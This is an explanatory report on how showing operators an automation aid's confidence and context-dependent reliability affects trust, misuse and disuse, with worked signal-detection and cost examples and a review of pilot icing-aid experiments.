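# Displaying automation confidence and context-dependent reliability to operators

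## What is an operator told about an aid's reliability, and why does it matter?

A decision aid is automation that gives a diagnosis, a warning or a recommendation and leaves a person to accept or reject it. Air traffic controllers use such aids to spot aircraft that may come too close together, and military operators use them to manage uninhabited vehicles. No aid is right every time, and most are right more often under some conditions. But operators usually learn only an overall success rate, or nothing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested whether operators do better when they know more.

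A hypothetical aid in a water utility's control room classifies each drop in network pressure as either a burst main or a harmless surge in demand. Over the past year it was right 70% of the time. At two in the afternoon it reports a burst main in the city center, and the operator has to decide whether to send a crew to dig up the street.

An overall reliability of 70% can help an operator decide whether to always follow the aid or always check it, but it doesn't help identify the 30 wrong reports in every hundred. Suppose half the reports come at night, when demand is steady and the aid is right 90% of the time, and half come by day, when demand swings and it is right 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, but a daytime report is no more reliable than a coin toss between two answers. Of every 100 reports, 5 of the 50 at night and 25 of the 50 by day are wrong. An operator who knew this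 could accept the night reports and use the available checking time on the day reports, which contain five sixths of the errors.

### Four kinds of information about the same aid

The 70% is the aid's overall reliability, the share of all cases in which it is right. The split between night and day is context-related reliability, which varies with identifiable conditions such as weather, sensor state or phase of work. Operators can use this information only if they can tell which condition holds. Later experiments gave operators this kind of information and counted the failures they caught.

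System confidence is narrower still, being the aid's own estimate of how likely its current output is to be right. The display might read "burst main, 85%" this afternoon because two neighboring sensors agree, and "burst main, 55%" an hour later. An experiment with pilots tested an icing aid whose confidence value changed in this way during the flight. To be useful, the value must be calibrated, meaning that advice given at 85% confidence turns out right 85% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an aid that is right 70% of the time overall could display 70% beside every report and be perfectly calibrated, but this would add nothing to the overall figure.

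An aid can explain its advice without giving a probability. The water aid might list the sensors and demand forecast it used, and an operator who knows that the fire brigade has just opened a hydrant would see that the aid left this out. Researchers call this kind of explanation transparency. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, and an aid recommended one. In the more transparent condition, a bar graph showed which hazards on each vehicle's path the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each one. If there was a thunderstorm on the path but no storm symbol above the bar, the participant could see that the aid had left the storm out.

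Explaining an aid's advice to operators can have different effects from showing them its confidence, so Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied the two separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They also note that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice, which is not the same as making them better at judging it.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

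Much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, here the automation, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to the result. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. An operator can trust an aid without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on.

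Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including changes caused by the situation. A water operator who trusts the aid at a steady 70%, day and night, has the average right but overtrusts the aid every afternoon and distrusts it every night. Displaying an overall reliability figure cannot correct this, even if the figure is accurate.

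Misuse and disuse are the corresponding errors in behavior. Parasuraman and Riley, who made the terms standard in 1997, described misuse as overreliance and disuse as neglect or underuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

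Experiments on advice need definitions of misuse and disuse that can be counted. Gegoff and colleagues define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes another definition that compares the aid's accuracy with the operator's own, so that disuse means distrusting an aid that is more accurate than oneself. An operator who would be right 60% of the time alone, and who follows the 70% aid on every report, behaves appropriately by this second definition but commits 30 misuses per hundred reports by the first. This report uses the first, case-by-case definition from here on, because a display about the present case is meant to prevent those 30 misuses.

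Misuse can arise from complacency or automation bias. Complacency is monitoring the automation too little, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Automation bias is treating the automation's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. It can produce an error of omission, where the operator overlooks a burst because the aid gave no alert, or an error of commission, where the operator sends a crew even though the flow meter on the next screen contradicts the aid's report. The usual protection against both is cross-checking, which means consulting the underlying information before accepting or rejecting the output. Cross-checking takes time and attention away from other work, so it adds to the operator's monitoring workload.

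### How to score an operator's use of advice

Suppose three operators each receive the same 100 reports from the water aid, 70 correct and 30 wrong. The aid can give only two answers, so an operator who rejects a wrong report is left with the right answer.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Right in the end (of 100) |
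|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 63 | 12 | 90% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 75 |
| Skeptical | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70 |
| Discerning | 63 | 24 | 90% | 80% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 87 |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. The trusting operator commits 18 misuses and 7 disuses, while the skeptical operator commits 9 misuses and 21 disuses.

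Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise. Write H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong advice accepted (one minus the correct rejection rate), and let z turn a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice
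- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is how readily the person agrees whatever the quality of the advice; negative values mean a lean toward agreeing

The trusting and skeptical operators have almost the same sensitivity but differ in how willing they are to agree with the aid. The skeptical operator catches more of the aid's errors but still gets 70 answers right, the same number as accepting every answer from the aid would give. When an aid is right most of the time, it is better to lean toward agreement unless one kind of error is much worse than the other. If each misuse counted ten times as much as each disuse, the trusting operator's errors would total 187 units and the skeptical operator's 111.

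A rise in the hit rate, reported alone, is therefore weak evidence that a display helps. The display may only have made operators more willing to agree with the aid, in which case the correct rejection rate will have fallen. Designers want the discerning operator, who accepts as many correct reports as the trusting operator and rejects twice as many wrong ones.

Published hit rates still need to be interpreted with some care. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when the participant both accepted the correct plan and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate, which is a stricter test than acceptance alone.

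Alarm research uses "hit" differently, to mean that the event occurred and the alarm sounded. If a simple pressure alarm at the same utility runs for 1,000 hours, 10 of which contain a burst, and sounds in 9 of those 10, its hit rate is 90%. If it also sounds in 50 of the 990 hours without a burst, then despite the high hit rate, only 9 of its 59 alarms (about 15%) are genuine and the other 85% are false. Alarm researchers call the 15% figure the positive predictive value, and it corresponds to the reliability of a piece of advice. The negative predictive value is the matching figure for silence, the share of quiet periods in which nothing was wrong.

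Schuler pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking as the positive predictive value rose, and more often trusted silence without checking as the negative predictive value rose. They also cross-checked more when the automation performed worse. This becomes a practical problem when events are rare. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by setting the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is.

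### Automation that helps until it fails

Information about an aid's reliability matters because operators may not reliably notice its failures on their own, which is a long-standing concern. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, particularly where designers leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Because the automation does the routine work, the person who must step in when it fails may know less about the state of the process than someone who had been running it by hand.

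Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and others later named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. When automation does more of a task, performance is better and workload lighter while the automation works, but performance is worse when it fails. In a 2020 reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount that their pooled analysis of 18 studies supported this trade-off. They also accept that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex working settings.

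Two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), tested for the effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator used a computerized system that supported them through operating procedures at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues replied that what failed was a valve in the plant, while the support system kept working. This objection seems strong, because an aid that helps with fault management and does not break should not be expected to harm it. The study also did not measure routine performance, and operators' ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation. These objections weaken the counterexample but do not establish that the effect occurs in complex real work, and Wickens and colleagues concede that how far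 it extends there is an open question.

The laboratory evidence is firmer. The founding study is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a target centered with a joystick, keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watch the gauges of an aircraft system, all at the same time. The first two tasks were manual. Automation handled the third, and participants had to catch whatever it missed.

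*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes in detail what appears to be the first of the two experiments. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. Normally a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. For some participants the automation corrected either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

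People with the alternating automation detected 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for people with the constant automation. The gap appeared within about 20 minutes. According to the 1992 report, the constant group improved when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but did not catch up.

Two results are evidence against the view that the constant group was being sensible. That view has some support, since some theorists hold that it is adaptive to check a source less when it has been right before, and the experimenters had told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel. But the alternating group had the same instructions and caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on either manual task. Within the constant group, people whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in 16 also did not differ significantly from people whose automation missed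 2, although sensible checkers should have watched the worse automation more closely. This second result is weaker evidence because the 24 participants were spread over four subgroups.

In the other experiment, people only had to monitor the gauges. They detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when other work competed for their attention. A complacent temperament doesn't seem to explain the misses either. Lee and See cite a related study in which, unexpectedly, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures under constant reliability, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

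Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people who use automation of constant reliability decide early how good it is and stop revising that view. If so, a general warning is a poor remedy, because the experimenters had already told these participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but not when it would be less reliable. It would make little sense to vary an aid's reliability on purpose just to keep operators alert, so the displays tested since then are designed to show operators when the aid's reliability has changed.

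## How much could a confidence value improve decisions?

A confidence value can improve decisions only by changing what the operator does in particular cases, which puts a calculable limit on the improvement. Suppose an aid marks half of its advice "high confidence" and the other half "low confidence". The high-confidence advice is right 90% of the time and the low-confidence advice 60%, so the aid is right 75% of the time overall. An operator working without the aid is right 83% of the time.

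If the labels are hidden and the operator must either always follow the aid or always work alone, working alone is better, at 83% against 75%. With the labels, the operator can follow the high-confidence advice and work out the other half of the cases alone. This gives 86.5%, the average of 90% and 83%. The labels therefore make the aid useful even though it is worse than the operator overall, and they halve the number of cases the operator has to work out.

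The calculation assumes that the operator is still right 83% of the time on the low-confidence cases. That is often optimistic, because a noisy sensor or an ambiguous picture makes a case hard for both the operator and the aid. All of the gain over working alone comes from the high-confidence half, where the aid's 90% accuracy replaces the operator's. If the operator's 83% average consists of 88% on the high-confidence cases and 78% on the rest, the same strategy gives 84%, a gain of one point. If the split is 90% and 76%, the gain is zero. But if the operator is better on the cases where the aid is weak, with 76% on the high-confidence cases and 90% on the others, the pair reaches 90%.

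Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show that a user who cannot tell good advice from bad can do worse with an aid than either would do alone. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem, so accuracy on those cases drops to 40% and overall accuracy is 55%. If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, overall accuracy rises to 66%, still below the 70% from accepting everything. It reaches 74% if the user can predict his or her own success 70% of the time and uses the aid only when expecting to fail.

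Overlapping errors also reduce these gains. Lehner and colleagues consider an aid that solves every problem the user would have solved. If the user's accuracy after rejecting advice stays at 60% with or without this overlap, the overlap cuts the discriminating user's result from 74% to 67%, and accepting everything is again the better policy. Lehner and colleagues call the effect of the overlap small, but their comparison also changes the user's accuracy after rejecting advice.

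### When is a check worth its cost?

Operators can often check a piece of advice without solving the whole problem themselves. Whether they should depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- q, the chance that a check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss from an uncaught error
- k, the cost of checking

Accepting the advice unchecked costs p × L on average. Checking costs k every time and still leaves an average loss of p × (1 − q) × L from errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when k + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

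**p × q × L > k**

A confidence value tells the operator p, the chance that the advice is wrong, for the present case. If q is 0.8, L is 100 and k is 10, the threshold for checking is p = 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.125. The operator should therefore accept high-confidence advice from the aid above, which is wrong 10% of the time, and check low-confidence advice, which is wrong 40% of the time. Without the labels, the operator knows only that 25% of the advice is wrong and should check all of it.

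| Policy, per 100 cases | Checks | Errors left uncaught | Total cost if a check costs 10 | Total cost if a check costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Check low-confidence advice only | 50 | 9 | 1,400 | 2,150 |
| Check everything | 100 | 5 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

When a check costs 10, the labels reduce the total cost from 1,500 to 1,400. The whole saving comes from a sensible operator making 50 fewer checks, which raises the number of uncaught errors from 5 to 9. An experimenter would conclude that the display had done harm if they counted only caught errors, or that it was a success if they measured only workload.

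When a check costs 25, the same labels have the opposite effect on uncaught errors. The threshold is now 31.25%, so an operator without labels should accept everything and let all 25 errors through. An operator with labels should check the low-confidence half, which reduces uncaught errors to 9. A confidence display can therefore increase or reduce uncaught errors, depending partly on how much operators checked before they had it.

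An employer who finds 9 uncaught errors unacceptable is assigning a higher loss to each one. At L = 200, the threshold falls to 6.25% and the operator should go back to checking everything. The rule also assumes that checking never leads the operator to reject correct advice. If this happens in one of every twenty checks of correct advice, and the loss is again 100, the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 17.6%.

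Much of k is attention, which people seem to conserve. Schuler had participants use an aid to look for threats in images while keeping up a separate tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy on the threats to free attention for the tracking. Reading the aid's output can also take time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes into two categories and responded more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid.

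### Looking less often without being complacent

Similar reasoning applies to automation that runs continuously, such as a controller that keeps a reservoir at the right level. The operator has to decide how often to check it. Suppose each check costs c, failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each failure costs v per hour until the operator notices it. An operator who checks every T hours notices a failure T/2 hours late on average, so the hourly cost is c/T + λvT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λv)).

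If each look loses 1 unit of value, an unnoticed failure loses 50 units an hour and the controller fails once every 25 hours, the operator should look once an hour. If a better controller fails once every 100 hours, the best interval is two hours. The average delay before the operator notices a failure then doubles from 30 minutes to an hour, even though the operator is still looking at the best interval. An experimenter who counted only failures noticed within 30 minutes would record a detection rate of 50% with the worse controller and 25% with the better one.

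In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this kind of argument against how researchers had used the word "complacency". They held that an operator is complacent only if he or she looks less often than the optimal rate. In their view, missed failures alone cannot establish this, because an operator who looks at the optimal rate will still miss some. They added that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

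Complacency would explain the low detection rate that Parasuraman and colleagues found with constantly reliable automation, but people who were dividing their attention well might also have produced it. Telling these explanations apart requires a model of the best possible monitoring for the task. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built one for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, the optimal sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, so the square-root rule above does not apply to every task.

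When researchers applied the model to data from earlier work, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. This counts against the view that such people are simply being sensible. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less so. The most natural reading is that they were still learning how to divide their attention. A display that showed when failures had become more likely could shorten that learning, because operators would not have to infer the failure rate from the few failures they noticed.

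### Combining the aid's evidence with one's own

Following, ignoring and checking are all fairly crude ways to use advice. An ideal user would weigh the aid's evidence against his or her own in every case, and the standard method for this uses odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 85% corresponds to odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. If two sources of evidence are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are the product of the separate odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

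log-odds (combined) = log-odds (aid) + log-odds (own evidence)

Suppose the water utility's operator is 70% confident from the flow meters that a pressure drop is a harmless surge. The log-odds of a burst main are then −0.85. If the aid reports a burst with 85% confidence, it adds 1.73, which brings the log-odds to +0.89 (calculated before rounding). The chance of a burst is then 71%, so the operator should side with the aid. If the aid reports a burst with 55% confidence, it adds only 0.20, the chance of a burst is 34%, and the operator should keep treating the drop as a surge. An operator who knew only that the aid is right 70% of the time overall would add 0.85 in both cases and get a 50% chance of a burst.

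Adding log-odds is correct only if the evidence is independent. If the operator's view and the aid's report come from the same faulty sensor, the sum counts that sensor twice.

Signal detection theory gives the best result such a combination can achieve over many cases. The measure is again d′, but here it describes how well a person or an aid tells burst from surge, rather than how well a person tells correct advice from wrong. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) compares two kinds of aid. If the aid passes on its full, graded evidence, the best combined sensitivity is √(d′H² + d′A²), where H is the human and A is the aid. If the aid gives only a yes or a no, some information is lost, and the best combined sensitivity is well approximated by √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A).

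The table applies this to an operator whose own d′ is 1. The percentages are the share of correct answers when both states are equally common and the decision maker has no bias toward either.

| Aid alone | Operator alone | Best with yes/no advice | Best with graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.5 (60%) | d′ = 1 (69%) | 1.08 (71%) | 1.12 (71%) |
| d′ = 1 (69%) | d′ = 1 (69%) | 1.30 (74%) | 1.41 (76%) |
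| d′ = 2 (84%) | d′ = 1 (69%) | 2.06 (85%) | 2.24 (87%) |

For a perfect user, graded evidence adds at most about two percentage points over plain yes/no advice in these examples. Yes/no advice helps most when the aid and the operator are about equally good, because when one is much better, the other adds little.

Even a plain yes or no from the aid should change how much evidence the operator requires. After an alert, the operator should accept weaker signs of a burst, and after silence should require stronger ones. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the right size of this shift depends only on how informative the aid is, not on the operator's own skill or on how serious a miss or a false alarm would be. An operator who shifts too far for a poor aid can do worse than with no aid, and one who shifts too little for a good aid does worse than the aid alone.

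### How far people fall short

Most people do not come close to the ideal. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports the most detailed comparison. In three experiments with about 37 people each, participants judged whether a picture made of random orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue. The true split was only 52 to 48. An aid that participants knew was right 93% of the time gave its answer before the picture appeared.

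Alone, they were right about 84% of the time. With the aid they reached about 90%, which is less than they would have achieved by copying its answer every time. By the formulas above, ideal use of the aid's yes/no answers would have given about 95%, and ideal use of its graded evidence about 96%. People could therefore have gained most of the missing accuracy by giving more weight to the yes/no answers. Two of the three experiments did display a rating of the strength of the aid's evidence, with no measurable benefit.

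Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how two decision makers might pool their judgments, ranging from ideal weighting to tossing a coin whenever they disagree. Participants' overall sensitivity was closest to the prediction of a model in which the person defers to the aid at random, with a probability equal to the aid's reliability, but the detailed pattern of their answers did not fit that model. Participants required less evidence to agree with the aid than to disagree with it, but they adjusted only about half as far as they should have. Earlier signal detection researchers had found the same reluctance to adjust and named it "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the response criterion.

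In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found errors in both directions. Eighty students sorted good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Their own sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.8. Half then worked with a more sensitive system (d′ = 2.6) and half with a less sensitive one (d′ = 1.05).

Students with the better system reached 2.0 without feedback on whether each decision was right, which was not significantly better than working alone. With feedback they reached 2.5. Students with the worse system fell to 1.6 with or without feedback, so the aid made them worse. Ideal use would have given about 2.9 with the better system and 1.9 with the worse one. Self-confidence did not predict how much the students relied on the system. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate and feel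 that both partners should contribute, whatever their relative skill. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

People seem to underuse aids more as the aids become more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People performed close to the ideal with the 60% aid, because ignoring it was nearly the right thing to do, but became much less efficient as reliability rose. In a later experiment with 127 people, *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people most need the help. Its supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, calculates the ideal for a user who has the participant's own unaided skill and receives only yes/no cues, so the comparison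 is fair.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the colored-dot finding in a security search task, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) replicated it in a face comparison task. A general inability to pool judgments does not seem to explain the finding, since McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combine their judgments much more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

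In the dot and product experiments, people trusted good automation too little, which is the opposite of complacency. They had the evidence in front of them and nothing else to do, so they could easily form their own opinion. In the complacency experiments, other tasks competed for participants' attention. A confidence display may therefore have to correct disuse in one workplace and misuse in another.

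### When a confidence value is worthless

A confidence value that varies without tracking accuracy is as worthless as one that never varies, even to a perfect user, and it can do harm if the operator believes it. If the aid in the first example assigned its labels at random, both halves of its advice would be right 75% of the time. An operator who followed the "high-confidence" half and decided the rest alone would get 79% of cases right, compared with 83% without the aid.

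A confidence value can be calibrated and informative but still have no effect on the decision. In the checking example, if the loss from an uncaught error rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 1.25%. High-confidence advice is wrong 10% of the time, so the operator should check everything with or without the labels. The more serious the errors, the lower the error rate of high-confidence advice must be before the labels can save any work. Here, they would help only if the aid could identify some advice that is wrong less than about once in 80 cases. If instead the loss stays at 100 and a check costs 35, the threshold is about 44%, and even the low-confidence advice isn't worth checking.

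## Did continually updated confidence help pilots handle icing?

A pilot whose aircraft is collecting ice faces a harder version of the water operator's problem, because the pilot has less time and the right response depends on where the ice is.

Ice on the wing disturbs the airflow, so the wing can stall (lose much of its lift) at a speed that would normally be safe. Often one side stalls before the other and the aircraft rolls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, add power and give up some height to regain speed. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that normally pushes down and keeps the nose from dropping. The nose then pitches down without pilot input, typically just after the pilot extends the flaps for landing. To recover from this, the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. Lowering the nose, as for a wing stall, would make things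 worse, and on an approach there may be too little height left to correct the mistake.

Even experienced crews can find it difficult to recover from an icing upset. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 40 newly hired airline pilots in which fewer than half recovered. They seem to have followed their ordinary stall training by applying full power and trying to lose as little height as possible, when they needed to give up height to gain speed.

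*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reviews a project, funded mainly by NASA, to give pilots better information. The researchers sent 6,407 questionnaires to pilots at nine regional airlines and got 386 back. Of those who replied, 93% said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, and they look only if they already suspect ice. Few respondents mentioned subtler signs, such as needing extra power to hold speed or seeing the autopilot make unusual adjustments. The worst encounters that respondents described began suddenly and got worse quickly.

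The project also included a fictional accident that shows how the cues can mislead. A commuter aircraft makes a steep approach to an unfamiliar runway with its flaps fully extended. The tail's de-icing equipment has failed, but the ice probe is on the nose and does not reveal the failure. The crew are busy with new charts and a broken hydraulic pump when the tailplane stalls. Deters, Dimock and Selig later programmed a tailplane stall and a roll upset into the project's flight simulator.

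### The Smart Icing System

Unlike conventional sensors, which detect ice, the Smart Icing System was meant to estimate how the ice was affecting the aircraft. It would do this by comparing how the aircraft was flying with how one without ice would fly under the same conditions. It would then run the de-icing equipment, warn the pilot and, in severe icing, stop the aircraft from entering maneuvers it could no longer perform safely.

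A neural network, a program that learns from examples, estimated the severity of the icing as a single number. Its inputs included airspeed, the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, engine power, and the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces. Across 230 simulated ten-minute flights, only 0.31% of the sampled estimates were off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a standard iced one.

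That was an easy test, because the researchers had taken the training examples from the same 230 flights. Bragg and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy to their model of the hinge forces, which real sensors might not match. The network also had a simpler task than the pilot, since the simulated ice formed on both the wing and the tailplane and the network did not yet have to tell wing icing from tailplane icing.

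The project found conditions that could make such a system less reliable. In flights with a NASA research aircraft, turbulence seems to have inflated the measured loss of lift. In simulation, long waves in the atmosphere reduced the aircraft's performance much as ice does. A confidence value could take both conditions into account. The cockpit design included a small display for the system's "continuously updated" reliability, but Bragg and colleagues do not explain how the system would have calculated it.

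### What wrong advice cost

The project tested the advice alone before testing a confidence display. Sarter and Schroeder published this first experiment in 2001, and Bragg and colleagues summarize it. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. They flew in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced airframe or iced controls. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

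Pilots stalled in 30% of icing encounters without the aid, 18% with accurate information, and 89% with inaccurate information. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a command or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Commands were probably more harmful because pilots could follow them without working out the response themselves. A pilot who reads "ice on tailplane" still has to decide what to do, and may notice in the process that the diagnosis doesn't fit what the aircraft is doing. Bragg and colleagues still saw a use for commands when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of sometimes acting wrongly.

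Judging by the stall figures, the aid may have done more harm than good. If its advice is accurate in 70 of every 100 encounters, the expected number of stalls is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39, compared with 30 for pilots without the aid. The two numbers are equal when the advice is accurate about 83% of the time. If it is accurate less often than that, pilots who respond to it as these pilots did would stall less often without it.

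The aid could still help pilots who knew when to ignore it. If they used it only when it was right and otherwise did as well as unaided pilots, they would stall in about 22 of every 100 encounters. The project listed trust calibration first among its plans for further human factors research.

### The experiment with updated confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a continually updated confidence value would help them handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid. The "fixed" group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the "updated" group also saw the confidence value.

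Price (2012), in the later dissertation *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the overall reliability as 70% and describes the updated display as a line graph of the aid's confidence in the current trial and the four before it. Spain (2009), in another later dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, reports that the confidence value moved between three levels (89%, 50% and 25%).

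Pilots who saw continually updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Price reports a two-to-one difference in errors on the main task. Pilots in the updated group were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, for example by abandoning a wing-stall recovery when the nose kept dropping.

The fixed group accepted wrong advice more often, especially when the workload was high. This fits the earlier complacency experiments. A busy pilot has less time to compare the advice with the instruments, and the graph let pilots judge much more quickly whether the comparison was worth making. Price adds that the updated group were less anchored to the aid's initial advice. They were more likely to look at other information and reject the advice if it was wrong.

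The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, which is a little odd, since the fixed group already knew the overall figure. Perhaps the fixed group revised that figure based on their own experience. Spain reviews evidence that people expect automation to be perfect and remember its errors too readily, but this would make their estimates too low, whereas the fixed group accepted too much advice.

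### Why might the display have worked?

The updated group may have had fewer stalls because they had become better at telling good advice from bad, or because the graph, which regularly showed low values, had made them more skeptical of all of the aid's advice. The earlier experiment suggests that skepticism alone would have helped, because pilots with a 70% aid could expect fewer stalls if they ignored it altogether.

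The 2001 stall rates give a rough idea of what different ways of using the display could achieve. The table assumes that the three confidence values are calibrated, that the two lower ones are equally common, that the average confidence is 70%, and that pilots who ignore the aid do as well as pilots who never had it. The first three assumptions imply that about 63% of the advice has a confidence of 89%.

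| How pilots use the aid | Expected stalls per 100 encounters |
|---|---|
| Treat all advice as the 2001 pilots did | 39 |
| Accept advice as often as its stated confidence, at random | 32 |
| Ignore all advice | 30 |
| Use only the advice given at 89% confidence | 27 |
| Use only the advice that is right | 22 |

Blanket skepticism would cut stalls by about a quarter, from 39 to 30. The best simple rule, using only the 89% advice, would cut them by about 30%. If the two-to-one difference that Price reports applied to stalls, neither rule would fully explain it. This comparison is weak evidence because the experiments used different pilots and encounters, but it suggests that the reversals may have mattered a good deal. The 89% stall rate after wrong advice comes from pilots who mostly failed to recover from a bad start, and a pilot who changes course in time can follow wrong advice at first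 and still avoid a stall.

Spain reports that the pilots' compliance followed the aid's confidence, and Price reports that they complied less when confidence was low. This is some direct evidence against blanket skepticism, which would have led pilots to reject more advice at every confidence level. To settle the question, we would want each group's hit rate and correct rejection rate at each confidence level, from which we could calculate d′ and c. The number of stalls is a poor substitute. Price points out that different combinations of control inputs could keep the aircraft safe, so we can't tell from a stall or a safe landing whether the pilot accepted or rejected wrong advice.

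Spain treats a match between compliance and confidence as a sign of appropriate trust. That may be a sensible description of an attitude, but it is a poor rule for action. A pilot who accepts half of the 50% advice, with no other evidence about which half to choose, will do worse than one who ignores all of it. In the table, matching compliance to confidence produces slightly more stalls than having no aid. The actual harm was probably smaller, because pilots could also feel the aircraft and read the instruments.

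### Rejecting advice that happens to be right

If the confidence values are accurate, a quarter of the advice given at 25% confidence is correct. A pilot who rejects all of it rejects some correct advice, which counts as disuse under the case-by-case definition. An experimenter who looked only at the cases where the rejected advice was correct might conclude that the display had made the pilot distrust the aid too much.

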